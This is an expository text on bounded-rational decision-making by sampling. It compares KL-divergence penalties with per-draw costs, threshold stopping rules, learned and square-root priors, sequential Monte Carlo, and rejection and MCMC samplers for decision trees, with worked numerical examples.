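An agent that can keep sampling has to decide when another draw is no longer worth the time and energy. The free energy subtracts 1/α units of utility per nat of KL divergence, a penalty that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws. Time and energy usually grow with the number itself. An agent that makes a thousand draws instead of ten uses a hundred times as much energy, but the logarithm only triples. Penalizing the number of draws therefore leads to a different stopping rule than penalizing its logarithm.

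### The argument from additivity

Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm from their dart-throwing model of search. If a dart hits the target with probability p, they look for a cost f(p) that is continuous, rises as the target shrinks, and is additive, meaning that two stages cost the same as one. If the stages have probabilities p and q, then

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

Therefore f(p^k) = k f(p) for any whole number k, and continuity extends this to fractions. The only solutions are f(p) = −(1/α) ln p for some positive constant α. Since the search takes E[N] = 1/p draws on average, the cost f(p) is (1/α) ln E[N].

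The argument for the logarithm depends mostly on additivity, because the number of draws is also continuous in p and also rises as the target shrinks, but it is not additive. If each of two stages has a probability of one in ten, a direct search for both takes 100 draws on average, while two separate searches take 10 each. The logarithm is 2.3 nats for each stage and 4.6 for the direct search. Someone who has to make every draw has no reason to treat the 100 draws of the direct search as equivalent to the 20 draws of the two shorter ones.

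In the derivation, Ortega and colleagues also define an option's utility in an unusual way, as a constant minus the cost of accepting that option once it has come up. They follow the economists' idea of revealed preference, in which an agent's choices determine its utilities, so utility and search cost share a unit from the start. If utility comes from somewhere else, such as the price of a house, the derivation does not show that an agent should trade it against the KL divergence.

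### Describing the chosen draw

Data compression gives the logarithm a more concrete meaning, because a sender who shares the prior draws with a receiver only has to transmit the position of the chosen one. Harsha, Jain and colleagues, in *The Communication Complexity of Correlation*, prove that the average message needs at most

KL + 2 log2(KL + 1) + a constant

bits, with the KL divergence in bits, if the sender uses greedy rejection sampling.

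The position of the accepted draw can be sent in a short message even when finding that draw takes many samples. Flamich and Theis (2023) prove in *Adaptive Greedy Rejection Sampling* that the average logarithm of the position is at most KL + 1 + ln 2 nats, while the average position is as high as for the ordinary sampler. With the rare disease, whose target probability is 10 percent, the greedy sampler stops at the first draw nine times out of ten. Otherwise it continues until it draws the disease, which takes about 22,000 draws on average. The average position is therefore about 2,200, but the average logarithm of the position is only 0.94 nats, close to the KL divergence of 0.67.

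The KL divergence is thus a reasonable measure of effort for an agent whose effort grows with the logarithm of each run's length. This is roughly the case when the agent writes down the position of the chosen draw, because a number ten times as large takes only one more digit. But if the agent has to examine every draw up to the chosen one, its effort grows in proportion to the number of draws.

The ordinary sampler's position takes more bits to describe. Flamich shows that its entropy, the minimum average message length for someone who knows only how the position is distributed, is at least log2 M bits. For the disease, the entropy is about 12.5 bits, while the KL divergence is about one bit. Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding*, remove most of the excess without changing the sampler. Their "ring toss code" lets the receiver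 use the shared draws, and the shared random numbers for the acceptance tests, to work out how likely the sender is to accept each draw, averaged over all the targets the sender might have. Draws more likely to be accepted get shorter codes.

If I is the average KL divergence over those targets, in bits, the average message needs less than I + log2(I + 1) + 2.45 bits. The average length is also within 1.44 bits of a lower bound that holds for every code of this kind. "Optimal" in the paper's title refers to message length. The sampler still makes M draws on average, so the result supports a KL penalty for an agent limited by its capacity to store or pass on its choice.

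### Elementary computations

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, argue for the KL divergence without relying on sampling. They treat deliberation as a series of elementary computations, each of which shifts a small amount of probability from an option with a lower density ratio to one with a higher ratio. A cost function is any measure that rises with every such shift. Many measures qualify, including the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence.

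An agent can often split a decision into stages by first choosing a group of options and then an option within it. For a broad family of cost functions, Gottwald and Braun prove that splitting never raises the total cost. They also prove that if splitting never changes the total, the cost must be a multiple of the KL divergence. They tentatively suggest that the KL divergence is the part of the processing cost that no strategy can remove.

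Suppose an agent has to find one option among 1,024 that are equally likely under the prior. The KL divergence totals 10 bits whether the agent goes straight to the option or halves the set ten times. The chi-squared divergence is 1,023 for the direct route, one less than the mean number of prior draws. Each halving has a chi-squared divergence of 1, so the total for ten halvings is 10.

An agent can halve the set only if it can tell which half contains the option. It can do this with a sorted list, Gottwald and Braun's example of a search that takes logarithmic time, but not if it can only draw whole options and score them. The argument therefore makes the KL divergence a plausible minimum for the computation needed when a problem has structure that helps the search. Rejection sampling does not use such structure and can need far more computation.

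### Paying for each draw

Consider again the agent whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose each draw costs 0.01. With inverse temperature α, the rejection sampler makes about α draws and gets an expected utility of about 1 − 1/α. Its net return is

1 − 1/α − 0.01α

The agent's net expected utility is highest at α = 10, where it makes ten draws on average and gets an expected utility of 0.90, or 0.80 after subtracting the penalty for the draws.

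A simpler agent accepts the first option worth at least t. It makes 1/(1 − t) draws on average, and its accepted options are worth (1 + t)/2 on average, so its net return is

(1 + t)/2 − 0.01/(1 − t)

The best threshold is 1 − √0.02, or about 0.859. The agent then makes 7.1 draws on average and gets an expected utility of 0.93, or 0.86 after subtracting the utility lost to drawing samples.

McMillan and Rothschild call this the classical search problem. The searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw from a distribution and decides after each draw whether to stop. The draws might be job offers or price quotes. Vecon Lab (2025) offers a classroom experiment using a version with uniformly distributed draws, in which each participant receives the value of the accepted draw minus the total search cost.

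No other rule does better than the best threshold. Once the agent has paid for a draw, the money is gone, and if it rejects the draw it faces the same problem as at the start. Let V be the expected net return from starting again. The agent should accept any option worth more than V and reject any option worth less, so there is nothing to gain from a random test. V must also satisfy

cost per draw = E[max{U − V, 0}]

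where the average is over the prior. With evenly spread utilities the right-hand side is (1 − V)²/2, which equals 0.01 when V = 0.859. The best threshold is therefore the same number as the net return from the whole search.

The sampler with α = 10 makes mistakes in both directions. Starting again would give it a net return of 0.80, yet it rejects 57 percent of the draws worth more than that, and 14 percent of the options it accepts are worth less. These mistakes remain just as important as c, the utility each draw subtracts, gets smaller. For any small c, the sampler falls short of the maximum utility by 2√c and the threshold rule falls short by √(2c), so the sampler's loss is about 41 percent larger.

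The order reverses if the agent is penalized for KL divergence instead. The table uses a penalty of 0.1 per nat, which gives the free-energy policy α = 10.

| Rule | Mean draws | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Net return at 0.01 per draw | Net return at 0.1 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampler, α = 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
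| Threshold 0.859 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The sampler and the agent with a threshold of 0.80 get the same expected utility, but the threshold agent needs half as many draws. It moves further from the prior because it never accepts an option below 0.80, whereas the sampler sometimes accepts mediocre ones. To accept options in the right proportions, the sampler must also reject many good ones, and when each draw carries a penalty, every rejection adds to it.

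Goc and Flamich's theorem, under which no density ratio can exceed the mean number of draws M, gives a more general explanation. To maximize expected utility within that limit, an agent should multiply the prior probabilities of the options by M, starting with the best, until the new probabilities add up to 1. This restricts the prior to its best 1/M, as a threshold does.

This argument holds for any penalty that rises with the mean number of draws, E[N], including a logarithmic one. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat of ln E[N], the best free-energy sampler scores a net 0.67 and the best threshold rule scores a net 0.74. So a logarithmic penalty is not enough to justify the free-energy policy. That policy is optimal when the penalty applies to the KL divergence itself, which for this sampler is one nat less than ln E[N].

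Simon's house seller follows a rule of this kind. The rule sets U* below the best utility, so the theory of Ortega and colleagues excludes it.

### Parallel search and interruption

One reply is that an agent may be able to test many options at once. Ortega and colleagues note that an exhaustive search of N options can finish in time proportional to ln N if enough processors work in parallel. A logarithmic penalty is therefore realistic if only waiting time matters, though parallel processing doesn't reduce the total work. It also gives no reason to prefer the random test, because a threshold test is just as easy to run in parallel.

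Another reply is that agents often don't choose when to stop. Ortega and colleagues, like Ortega and Braun before them, treat the trade-off as an outside observer's description of an agent that runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee.

Modelling an agent as maximising free energy can be almost exactly right even when the agent has no inverse temperature and never accepts or rejects draws at random. Suppose an agent's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it always remembers its best draw so far until something interrupts it after ten draws. Its expected utility is 10/11, or 0.9091, and the KL divergence of its choices from the prior is 1.40 nats. The highest expected utility possible at that divergence is 0.9095, which the free-energy policy reaches with α at about 11.

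Rejection sampling is a poor choice for this agent, though. With α = 10, the sampler has a 35 percent chance of accepting nothing in ten draws, whereas an agent that remembers its best draw always has an answer. If each draw reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01 and the agent must fix the number of draws in advance, the optimal choice is to take the best of nine, which gives an expected payoff of 0.81 after that reduction.

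### How close to the best option?

Some theories of bounded rationality say nothing about the process of search and require only that the agent come within some margin ε of the best utility. Braun and Ortega prove that the free-energy policy meets this standard on average. If x* is the best option, then

E_P[U] ≥ max U − (1/α) ln [1/Q(x*)]

The proof takes two steps. The maximum free energy is the expected utility minus a cost that is never negative, so the expected utility is at least (1/α) ln Z. And Z is a sum of positive terms that includes Q(x*) exp(α max U), so

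(1/α) ln Z ≥ max U + (1/α) ln Q(x*)

With m options that are equally likely under the prior, ln [1/Q(x*)] is ln m. The expected utility is therefore within ε of the best whenever

α ≥ ln m / ε

The theorem shows only that decisions are then within ε of the optimum on average, though Braun and Ortega write that this holds for any decision. At any finite α, every option the prior allows still has some chance of being chosen.

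For a million options and a margin of 0.05, the formula requires α to be at least 276. This is often far more than necessary. If the utilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, α = 20 is enough, and the sampler makes about 20 draws. An agent that accepts the first option worth at least 0.95 also makes 20 draws on average, and all its choices are within the margin.

In less favourable cases the formula is not far off. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 999,999 are each worth 0.9585. At α = 276 the expected utility falls 0.038 short of the maximum, about three quarters of the margin. The sampler makes about 87,000 draws and still ends up with the best option only 9 percent of the time. Taking the first option drawn would lower expected utility by only another 0.0036. So although the required α grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, the guarantee does not show that the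 search takes few draws or is worth doing.

Braun and Ortega prove a stronger bound for utilities that differ by at least one unit, as ranks do. With a uniform prior, the shortfall is at most exp(−α) times the range of utilities, because the weights of successively worse options shrink at least as fast as a geometric series. With a million ranked options, α = 18.4 is enough to keep the shortfall to about a hundredth of a rank, compared with 1,382 under the general formula.

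They also consider an opponent who removes some of the options after the agent has set its probabilities. The remaining options keep their relative probabilities, which are again those of a choice posterior, so with a uniform prior the agent still comes within (ln m)/α of the best remaining option. But if the opponent removes everything above the threshold of a threshold rule, the rule gives no probability to the remaining options. Randomness can therefore be worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, when the agent doesn't know which options will be available.

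### One and done

The number of samples worth taking also depends on what else the agent could do with the time. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that makes a long series of decisions and tries to maximize its return per unit of time. The agent draws from the posterior, not the prior. In the simplest version, it chooses between two actions, one of which is correct. It draws k possible states of the world and takes the action that is correct in most of them.

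If p is the posterior probability of the likelier action and q is the chance that most samples favour it, the agent is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Vul and colleagues average the chance of being right over values of p spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A random guess is right 50 percent of the time. One sample raises this to 67 percent, three samples to 70 percent and five to 71 percent. An agent that knew the whole posterior would be right 75 percent of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

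Drawing more samples also leaves time for fewer decisions. If acting takes as long as drawing r samples, an agent that draws k samples per decision gets a return per unit of time proportional to its average payoff divided by 1 + k/r. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best for r below 10. When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing without sampling is best for small r. They find that sampling becomes better than guessing at r = 2, but the accuracy figures above give r = 3, since a single sample improves accuracy by only a third.

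The numbers are nearly the same for agents that can stop early once the samples clearly favour one action. With up to 32 actions to choose from, the best number of samples is still one over a wide range of effort per sample, although it reaches 75 when sampling takes very little effort. For a given effort per sample, the best number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions. People's response times grow in the same way, which is known as the Hick–Hyman law.

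If people choose their sample sizes sensibly, they should also take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this in 25 published experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People who take one sample per prediction should choose each outcome about as often as it occurs, and with more samples they should get closer to always choosing the likelier one. Vul and colleagues used this pattern to estimate the number of samples people took. The logarithms of the stakes and of the estimated sample sizes had a correlation of 0.61, which fits the prediction. However, nobody observed the samples directly, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

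Vul and colleagues speculate that r is about 10 for real thinking, because a typical laboratory trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. Their results assume that all mistakes are equally bad. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, an agent that relies on a single sample overlooks the bullet five times out of six. Vul and colleagues propose that such an agent should sample high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

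### When a single posterior sample is expensive

In this analysis, an agent that starts with prior draws must run a separate search for each posterior sample. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing an exact posterior sample is probably slow. A rejection sampler needs M prior draws on average to produce one, which divides r by M. Suppose acting takes as long as 60 prior draws and there is no penalty for wrong answers. If M is 4, then r is 15 and one posterior sample is worth drawing. If M is 100, then r is 0.6 and the agent does better to guess.

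Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, raise a similar objection about Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with a guess and repeatedly makes small random adjustments to it. The guesses eventually follow the posterior, but a single good sample can take thousands of adjustments. Statisticians usually discard the early values because they are biased towards the starting point. Lieder and colleagues ask whether an agent short of time should use them anyway.

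In their model, the agent estimates a quantity, and both its errors and its adjustments have a cost. Suppose the bias starts at B and each adjustment multiplies it by a factor s below 1. If an adjustment costs c, in the same units as the bias, the agent minimises

B s^i + c i

where i is the number of adjustments. It should stop when the bias has fallen to c / ln(1/s). For B = 1, s = 0.7 and c = 0.01, that means about ten adjustments and a remaining bias of 0.028. An agent with a worse starting point makes more adjustments but stops at the same bias. In their simulations, Lieder and colleagues find that about ten adjustments or fewer are optimal over a wide range of costs, roughly a hundredth of what statisticians traditionally recommend.

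They use this to explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a number that comes to mind first. In an earlier experiment by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, 54 people estimated six quantities, including the length of Mars's orbit around the sun, for which the natural starting point is 365 days. With one fitted parameter, the cost of an adjustment relative to the cost of an error, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's average adjustments. Six averages are a weak test. The estimated relative cost is better evidence, because it was higher for people who had to remember a string of letters at the same time (0.31) than for people who did not (0.18), as the model would suggest.

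Both analyses support stopping early, but they predict different behaviour. An agent that acts on one exact posterior sample makes choices that follow the posterior when averaged over many decisions, whereas an agent that stops adjusting early is biased towards its starting point, and averaging does not remove this bias.

### Reasoning about the cost of reasoning

All of these stopping rules assume that the agent can weigh the benefit of further thought against the resources it uses. Ortega and colleagues argue that this can't be a complete account of bounded rationality because of an old objection, that it leads to a regress. An agent that maximises U − C, where C is the penalty for evaluating each option, faces a problem of the same form as maximising U. Solving that problem carries its own penalty C′, which must also be subtracted, and so on. They conclude that no agent can take full account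 of its own resources, though it may still find such reasoning useful.

Researchers in artificial intelligence study this trade-off as rational metareasoning, which Lieder and colleagues describe as maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to computation. The agent stops when it expects further thought to lose more utility than it gains. Lieder and colleagues suppose that evolution and development have given people the ability to make this trade-off. If so, people don't have to derive a stopping rule for each decision.

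The search example shows how this can end the regress. Someone who has worked out the threshold of 0.859 only has to compare each new draw with it. If a comparison takes a tenth as much effort as a draw, the amount subtracted from the return for each draw rises from 0.01 to 0.011 and the best threshold falls to 0.852, with no further level of reasoning. The threshold doesn't have to be precise either. Any value between 0.80 and 0.90 gives a net return of at least 0.85, so refining a threshold in that range could gain the agent at most 0.009, less than the amount subtracted for one draw.

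This answer works best for familiar problems, because the agent needs to know roughly how the utilities are distributed to set the threshold. If it used a threshold of 0.859 where nothing was worth more than 0.80, it would search forever. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has to learn about the distribution from the same draws it is searching through, and deciding how many draws to use for learning is a harder problem than the original search.

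## Lowering the cost with a better prior or smaller steps

Besides deciding when to stop drawing, an agent that repeatedly meets the same kind of problem can learn a prior that produces good candidates more often. Within a single problem, it may be able to test a candidate one part at a time, or improve its current candidate instead of drawing a new one.

### Learning the prior

Suppose that task y comes up with frequency w(y) and has its own target P_y, and that the agent must use the same prior Q for every task. Let P̄ be the average of the targets, weighted by frequency. The average KL divergence then splits into two terms:

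Σ w(y) KL(P_y||Q) = Σ w(y) KL(P_y||P̄) + KL(P̄||Q)

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = P̄, so the best prior by this measure is the average of the targets. The remaining term is the mutual information between task and option, which is how much an observer could learn about the task by seeing which option the agent chose. Learning a better prior cannot remove this term, because a single prior cannot depend on which task comes next. If the agent needs each of 1,024 options equally often, the mutual information is 6.9 nats and a uniform prior is already the best.

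In choice problems, the target distribution depends on the prior. Suppose the diner, with α = ln 2, adopts each target distribution as the new habit. The probability of the third café rises from 0.10 to 0.40, then 0.78, then 0.94, and the mean number of draws falls from 4 to 2.0 and then 1.2. The diner eventually goes to the best café out of habit, with no information cost, even though α never changed.

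With several environments, the agent has to find a prior and a set of targets that fit each other. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, alternates between calculating the targets from the prior and averaging them to get a new prior. Each round requires the sum Z for every environment, which a bounded agent cannot compute. Grau-Moya and Braun avoid the sum by learning from accepted draws. Their agent has a prior Q_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and repeats three steps:

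1. Meet an environment at random.
2. Run the rejection sampler until it accepts an action x.
3. Change the parameters from θ to θ + (η/α) ∇ ln Q_θ(x), where η is a small learning rate.

The gradient ∇ ln Q_θ(x) points in the direction that makes x more probable. Accepted actions follow the target for the current environment, so the updates move the prior towards the average target and average out to zero once it gets there. In the simulations with ten actions and five environments, the prior converged to the Blahut–Arimoto solution, and the agent needed fewer samples per decision as it did. Agents with a higher inverse temperature took longer to converge. Their final priors were spread over the actions that were best in some environment, while agents with a low inverse temperature settled on a few actions that did well on average.

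In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors*, Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2018) use a variational autoencoder as the prior. This neural network learns to generate new examples similar to its training data. The agent takes an action from the network, improves it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and adds the result to the training data. They also test agents that have several priors and spend some of their steps choosing which one to start from.

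The test had six world states, each with a single best action, and the multi-prior agents had three networks. These agents generally achieved higher utility than agents with one network, and their advantage was larger when more steps were available. A single network has to serve all six states, so its suggestions start further from the best action on average.

A learned prior helps only if future tasks resemble past ones. An option the agent never accepts becomes less and less probable under the prior, so if a new task requires it, the search takes longer than it would have before learning.

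### The prior that needs the fewest draws

The prior with the lowest average KL divergence can still require far more draws than necessary. Suppose a task always has exactly one right answer out of 101. One answer is right 90 percent of the time, and each of the other 100 is right 0.1 percent of the time. Finding answer x takes 1/Q(x) draws on average, so the overall mean is

E[N] = Σ w(x)/Q(x)

where w(x) is how often x is the right answer. If the prior matches the frequencies, every term equals 1 and the mean is 101 draws. This is no better than a uniform prior, which ignores the frequencies altogether. The common answer takes only 1.1 draws, but each rare answer takes 1,000.

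The prior that minimises the mean is proportional to the square root of the frequency. Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, give a short proof based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σ √w(x))² = (Σ √(w(x)/Q(x)) × √Q(x))² ≤ (Σ w(x)/Q(x)) × (Σ Q(x)) = E[N]

The last step holds because the prior probabilities sum to 1. The two sides are equal when w(x)/Q(x) is proportional to Q(x), so Q(x) must be proportional to √w(x). In the example, the common answer is 900 times as frequent as each rare one, so it should be only 30 times as probable under the prior.

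| Prior | Draws, common answer | Draws, each rare answer | Mean draws | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 101 | 101 | 101 | 4.62 |
| Matches the frequencies | 1.1 | 1,000 | 101 | 0.79 |
| Square root of the frequencies | 4.3 | 130 | 16.9 | 1.81 |

To minimise nats, an agent should use a prior that matches the answer frequencies, and to minimise draws, it should use one proportional to their square roots. Grau-Moya and Braun's update leads to the matching prior here because it minimises the average logarithm of the mean number of draws. Their agent could learn the square-root prior by multiplying each update by the number of draws it made in that round. The pull towards answer x would then be proportional to w(x)/Q(x) rather than w(x), and the pulls would balance at the square-root prior. These updates would be noisier, since an occasional run of several hundred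 draws would move the prior a long way.

William Press derived the rule for security screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009). He considers a population with one wrongdoer, in which officials pick people at random for extra checks and keep no record of who has passed. Picking people in proportion to their probability of guilt, w, works no better on average than picking them uniformly, because officials keep checking the same innocent people. If a check recognises the wrongdoer only with probability s, the best sampling probability is proportional to √(w/s), so people who are harder to recognise should get more checks.

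Snider (2010) reaches the same rule in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target* and illustrates it with two hiding places, one of which holds the target 99 percent of the time. A searcher who looks in each place as often as it holds the target needs two looks on average. Looking in the likelier place 98 percent of the time reduces the average to about 1.5, and following the square-root rule, which means looking there 91 percent of the time, reduces it to 1.2.

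An agent that can remember what it has tried does better still. In the example with 101 answers, trying the common answer first and then each rare answer once takes 6.05 tries on average. Fijalkow and colleagues compare these methods for writing computer programs automatically, where a neural network assigns a probability to every possible program. In their example, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Sampling by those probabilities takes infinitely many tries on average, sampling by their square roots takes 5.83, and trying the programs from most to least probable takes 2. If the programs come from a grammar with a probability for each rule, the agent can build the square-root sampler without listing the programs, by taking the square root of each rule's probability and renormalising. But for some distributions, such as one where the nth answer's probability is proportional to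 1/n², the square roots have an infinite sum, and every sampler without memory takes infinitely many tries on average.

The rule also minimises only the mean. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argues that airport security has one chance to stop an attacker, so it should minimise the probability of a miss instead. In Meng's example, officials can check 220 of 880 passengers. Checking the 220 most suspicious misses the attacker 15 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the square-root rule and 75 percent for uniform sampling. With more rounds of checks, the best strategy moves towards uniform sampling.

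The same applies to an agent with a fixed sample budget. With ten draws, the agent fails to find the right one of the 101 answers 16 percent of the time using the square-root prior and 10 percent of the time using the matching prior. With 100 draws, the square-root prior does better, with a failure rate of 5 percent compared with 9 percent for the matching prior.

### Searching for one part at a time

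A thief who tries random combinations on a ten-digit lock needs 10^10 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief needs an average of ten tries per digit, or 100 in all. The KL divergence from a random guess to the right combination is 23 nats in both cases, but finding the digits one at a time means adding the ten tries for each digit instead of multiplying them.

Likewise, if the agent can score each part separately, the ten-part plan that took ten billion draws at α = 10 needs only ten draws per part, again 100 in all.

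To split a search without distorting the result, the agent must accept or reject each first part according to its density ratio, which is proportional to the average weight, under the prior, of all the options that begin with it. If the parts contribute to the utility independently, the later parts multiply this average by the same factor for every first part, so the agent can ignore them when testing the first part. If the parts interact, the agent has to work out the average for each first part, which can be as hard as the original problem.

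Suppose two routes look equally good at the start, but one in ten continuations of route A is acceptable, compared with nine in ten for route B. If the target is uniform over acceptable journeys and all continuations are equally likely under the prior, the agent should take route A 10 percent of the time. An agent that settles on a route before searching for a continuation takes route A half the time. It can correct this by returning to the start whenever a continuation fails, but then it loses most of the benefit of splitting the search into steps. A thief who restarts a ten-digit combination after every wrong digit still needs 10^10 attempts, although most of them end after one digit.

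Sequential Monte Carlo handles this problem by keeping many unfinished candidates at once. It extends each candidate by one part drawn from the prior, weights it by how good it looks so far, and copies candidates at random in proportion to their weights. Candidates with low weights tend to disappear, and the agent extends the copies in the next round.

With 100 candidates for the clicking lock, about ten have the right digit in each round, and the agent copies only those. The search takes 1,000 digit draws and fails about 0.03 percent of the time. In the route example, the agent starts with about 50 candidates on each route. After the next step, about 5 on route A and 45 on route B are still acceptable, so a random choice among them picks each route with roughly the right probability. With few candidates, the result is only approximate, and a misleading early score can eliminate every candidate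 on the better route before the later parts reveal the mistake.

If the lock never clicks and opens only when all ten digits are right, the agent can't tell which unfinished candidates have the right digits so far. The 100 candidates then have a one in a hundred million chance of including the right combination. One-way functions, which make inference hard in the worst case, also give the agent no usable hint when a guess is partly correct.

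An agent can also estimate the missing information. *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search and Value Functions* (2019) describes TreeSample, which builds a sample one variable at a time. It uses a limited number of evaluations to search a tree of partial configurations, estimates the value of each possible next step, and chooses one with a softmax rule. An exact value would account for every way of completing the configuration. TreeSample uses estimates instead, so the quality of its samples depends on how accurate they are.

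### Planning through a decision tree

A plan with several steps forms a tree, in which each node s is the sequence of moves so far. Ortega and colleagues give each node a prior Q(x|s) over the next move x, a reward R(x|s) for each move, and its own inverse temperature α(s). The value of a node is its free energy:

F(s) = (1/α(s)) ln Σ Q(x|s) exp(α(s) [R(x|s) + F(sx)])

where sx is the node that move x leads to. Some moves belong to chance or to other players, and the inverse temperature reflects this. As *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) shows, the formula picks the best move when α(s) is infinite, averages over the moves when it is 0, as for a roll of dice, and picks the worst when it is minus infinity, as for a hostile opponent.

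Calculating F(s) directly means working backwards from every leaf of the tree, but the recursive rejection sampler of Ortega and colleagues draws a path without calculating any free energies inside the tree. If every node has the same inverse temperature, the agent draws moves from the prior until it reaches a leaf, subtracting each reward from U* as it goes. The agent then accepts the path with probability exp(α(U − U*)), where U is the total reward of the path, including the value of the leaf. This is the ordinary sampler applied to whole paths. U* must be at least as high as the highest total reward of any path.

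The sampler needs an extra step where the inverse temperature changes between a node and the one below it. Let p be the probability that a single trial of the lower subtree succeeds. The upper node has to accept that subtree with probability

p^ξ, where ξ = α(s)/α(sx)

One equation in the paper inverts this ratio, but the pseudocode is correct. If ξ = 2, the agent runs the subtree twice and accepts only if both trials succeed. If ξ = 1/2, the agent must accept with probability √p, where p is the probability that one trial succeeds. Since √p is higher than p, the agent has to tolerate some failures. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, then reruns the subtree until a trial succeeds, adding penalties of 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and so on for successive failures. It gives up if the total penalty reaches the random number. If each trial succeeds 25 percent of the time, the procedure succeeds 50 percent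 of the time.

Suppose two equally likely moves lead to subtrees whose trials succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The agent chooses the second move 67 percent of the time if ξ = 1, 80 percent if ξ = 2, and 59 percent if ξ = 1/2. A higher inverse temperature at the upper node makes the agent more likely to choose the second move.

The method does not work when the inverse temperature changes sign, for example between an agent's move and an opponent's. The upper node should then accept with probability 1 divided by the average of X, where X is exp(α(U − U*)) at the lower node. Ortega and colleagues say they do not know how to do this efficiently, and instead test each draw against 1/X. This makes the acceptance probability the average of 1/X, which is usually larger. If X is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the acceptance probability should be 0.4, but the test gives 0.625.

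In *Monte Carlo methods for exact & efficient solution of the generalized optimality equations*, Ortega, Braun and Tishby (2014) claim exactness only for trees whose inverse temperatures all have the same sign. They also write that the number of proposals is "essentially independent" of the size of the tree. This is true of the tree's width if α is the same at every node, for the same reason that the number of options doesn't affect the number of proposals in a single choice.

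Depth has a different effect because rewards add up along a path. The table shows the mean number of paths drawn at α = 10 when the rewards at each step are evenly spread and U* equals the highest possible total. In the second column, each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1. In the third, the agent divides the rewards by the number of steps, so the total always lies between 0 and 1.

| Steps | Mean draws, rewards of 0 to 1 per step | Mean draws, total of 0 to 1 |
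|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 10^5 | 66 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 98 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 142 |

If the range of the total is fixed, the number of samples levels off at 148 as the tree gets deeper. In general, it never exceeds exp(α(U* − min U)), where min U is the lowest total. So the claim holds if the range stays the same as the tree grows, but not if each additional step widens it.

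Varying the inverse temperature between levels can make the number of proposals grow with depth even when the stakes are fixed. Suppose the levels alternate between α = 1 and α = 2 and every path falls short of U* by ln 2, so a trial at α = 1 succeeds half the time. A node with α = 2 runs the subtree below it 1.5 times on average, because it needs a second success whenever the first trial succeeds. A node with α = 1 runs the subtree below it twice on average, because it can continue after a failed trial. Each pair of levels therefore triples the number of leaves the agent visits. In a tree with 21 levels and α = 1 at the top and bottom, the agent visits about 118,000 leaves on average before accepting a path, compared with two if α = 1 throughout. This example falls within the scope of the 2014 paper's claim because all its inverse temperatures are positive.

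### Moving in small steps

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method in Lieder and colleagues' account of anchoring, can also sample from the choice posterior. If the prior draws the parts of an option independently, the agent can use the following procedure:

1. Redraw one part of the current option x from the prior to get a new option x′.
2. Move to x′ with probability min{1, exp(α(U(x′) − U(x)))}. Otherwise stay at x.
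3. Repeat for a chosen number of steps and act on the final option.

The agent always accepts a better option and sometimes accepts a worse one. It needs neither Z nor an aspiration level, because it compares each option only with the current one. Once the options follow the target distribution, moves from x to x′ are as common as moves from x′ to x, so the distribution stays the same. From any other starting distribution, the chain approaches the target as long as it can reach every option. The time it takes to get close is called its mixing time.

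This works well for the ten-part plan at α = 10, even if the agent can score only whole plans. Suppose the agent redraws the ten parts in turn. The largest density ratio for a single part is about 10, so each redraw has at least a one-in-ten chance of giving the part an exact draw from its own target, whatever value it had before. After 51 rounds, or 510 steps, the total variation distance from the target is below 5 percent. A rejection sampler needs 21 million draws on average for the same error.

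Now suppose there are 11 options in a row, all equally likely under the prior, and the agent can move only to a neighbouring option. The left end has a weight of one million, the right end has a weight of nine million, and the nine options between them each have a weight of 1. The target puts 90 percent of its probability on the right end. A rejection sampler needs only 9.9 draws on average to produce an exact sample.

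The chain starts at a random option and usually reaches one of the ends within a few dozen steps. By symmetry, it reaches each end first half the time. It accepts a proposed move away from the left end only one time in a million, and nine times out of ten it then returns to the left end before reaching the right one. Crossing from left to right takes about 20 million steps on average. An agent that stops after a thousand steps therefore chooses the left end half the time, when it should do so only 10 percent of the time. The agent can't detect this from the steps, because a chain stuck at the left end looks the same as one that has found the best option.

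Hihn and colleagues treat a chain that stops early as a model of bounded rationality, with the number of steps as the agent's resource. Their prior sets only the starting point and does not affect which moves the chain accepts. A short run therefore stays close to the prior, while a long run approaches a distribution that depends only on utility. They also raise the inverse temperature gradually during the run, so that early steps can move through poor options more easily. In their tests, utility had only one peak in each world state, so a chain could not get stuck on the wrong one.

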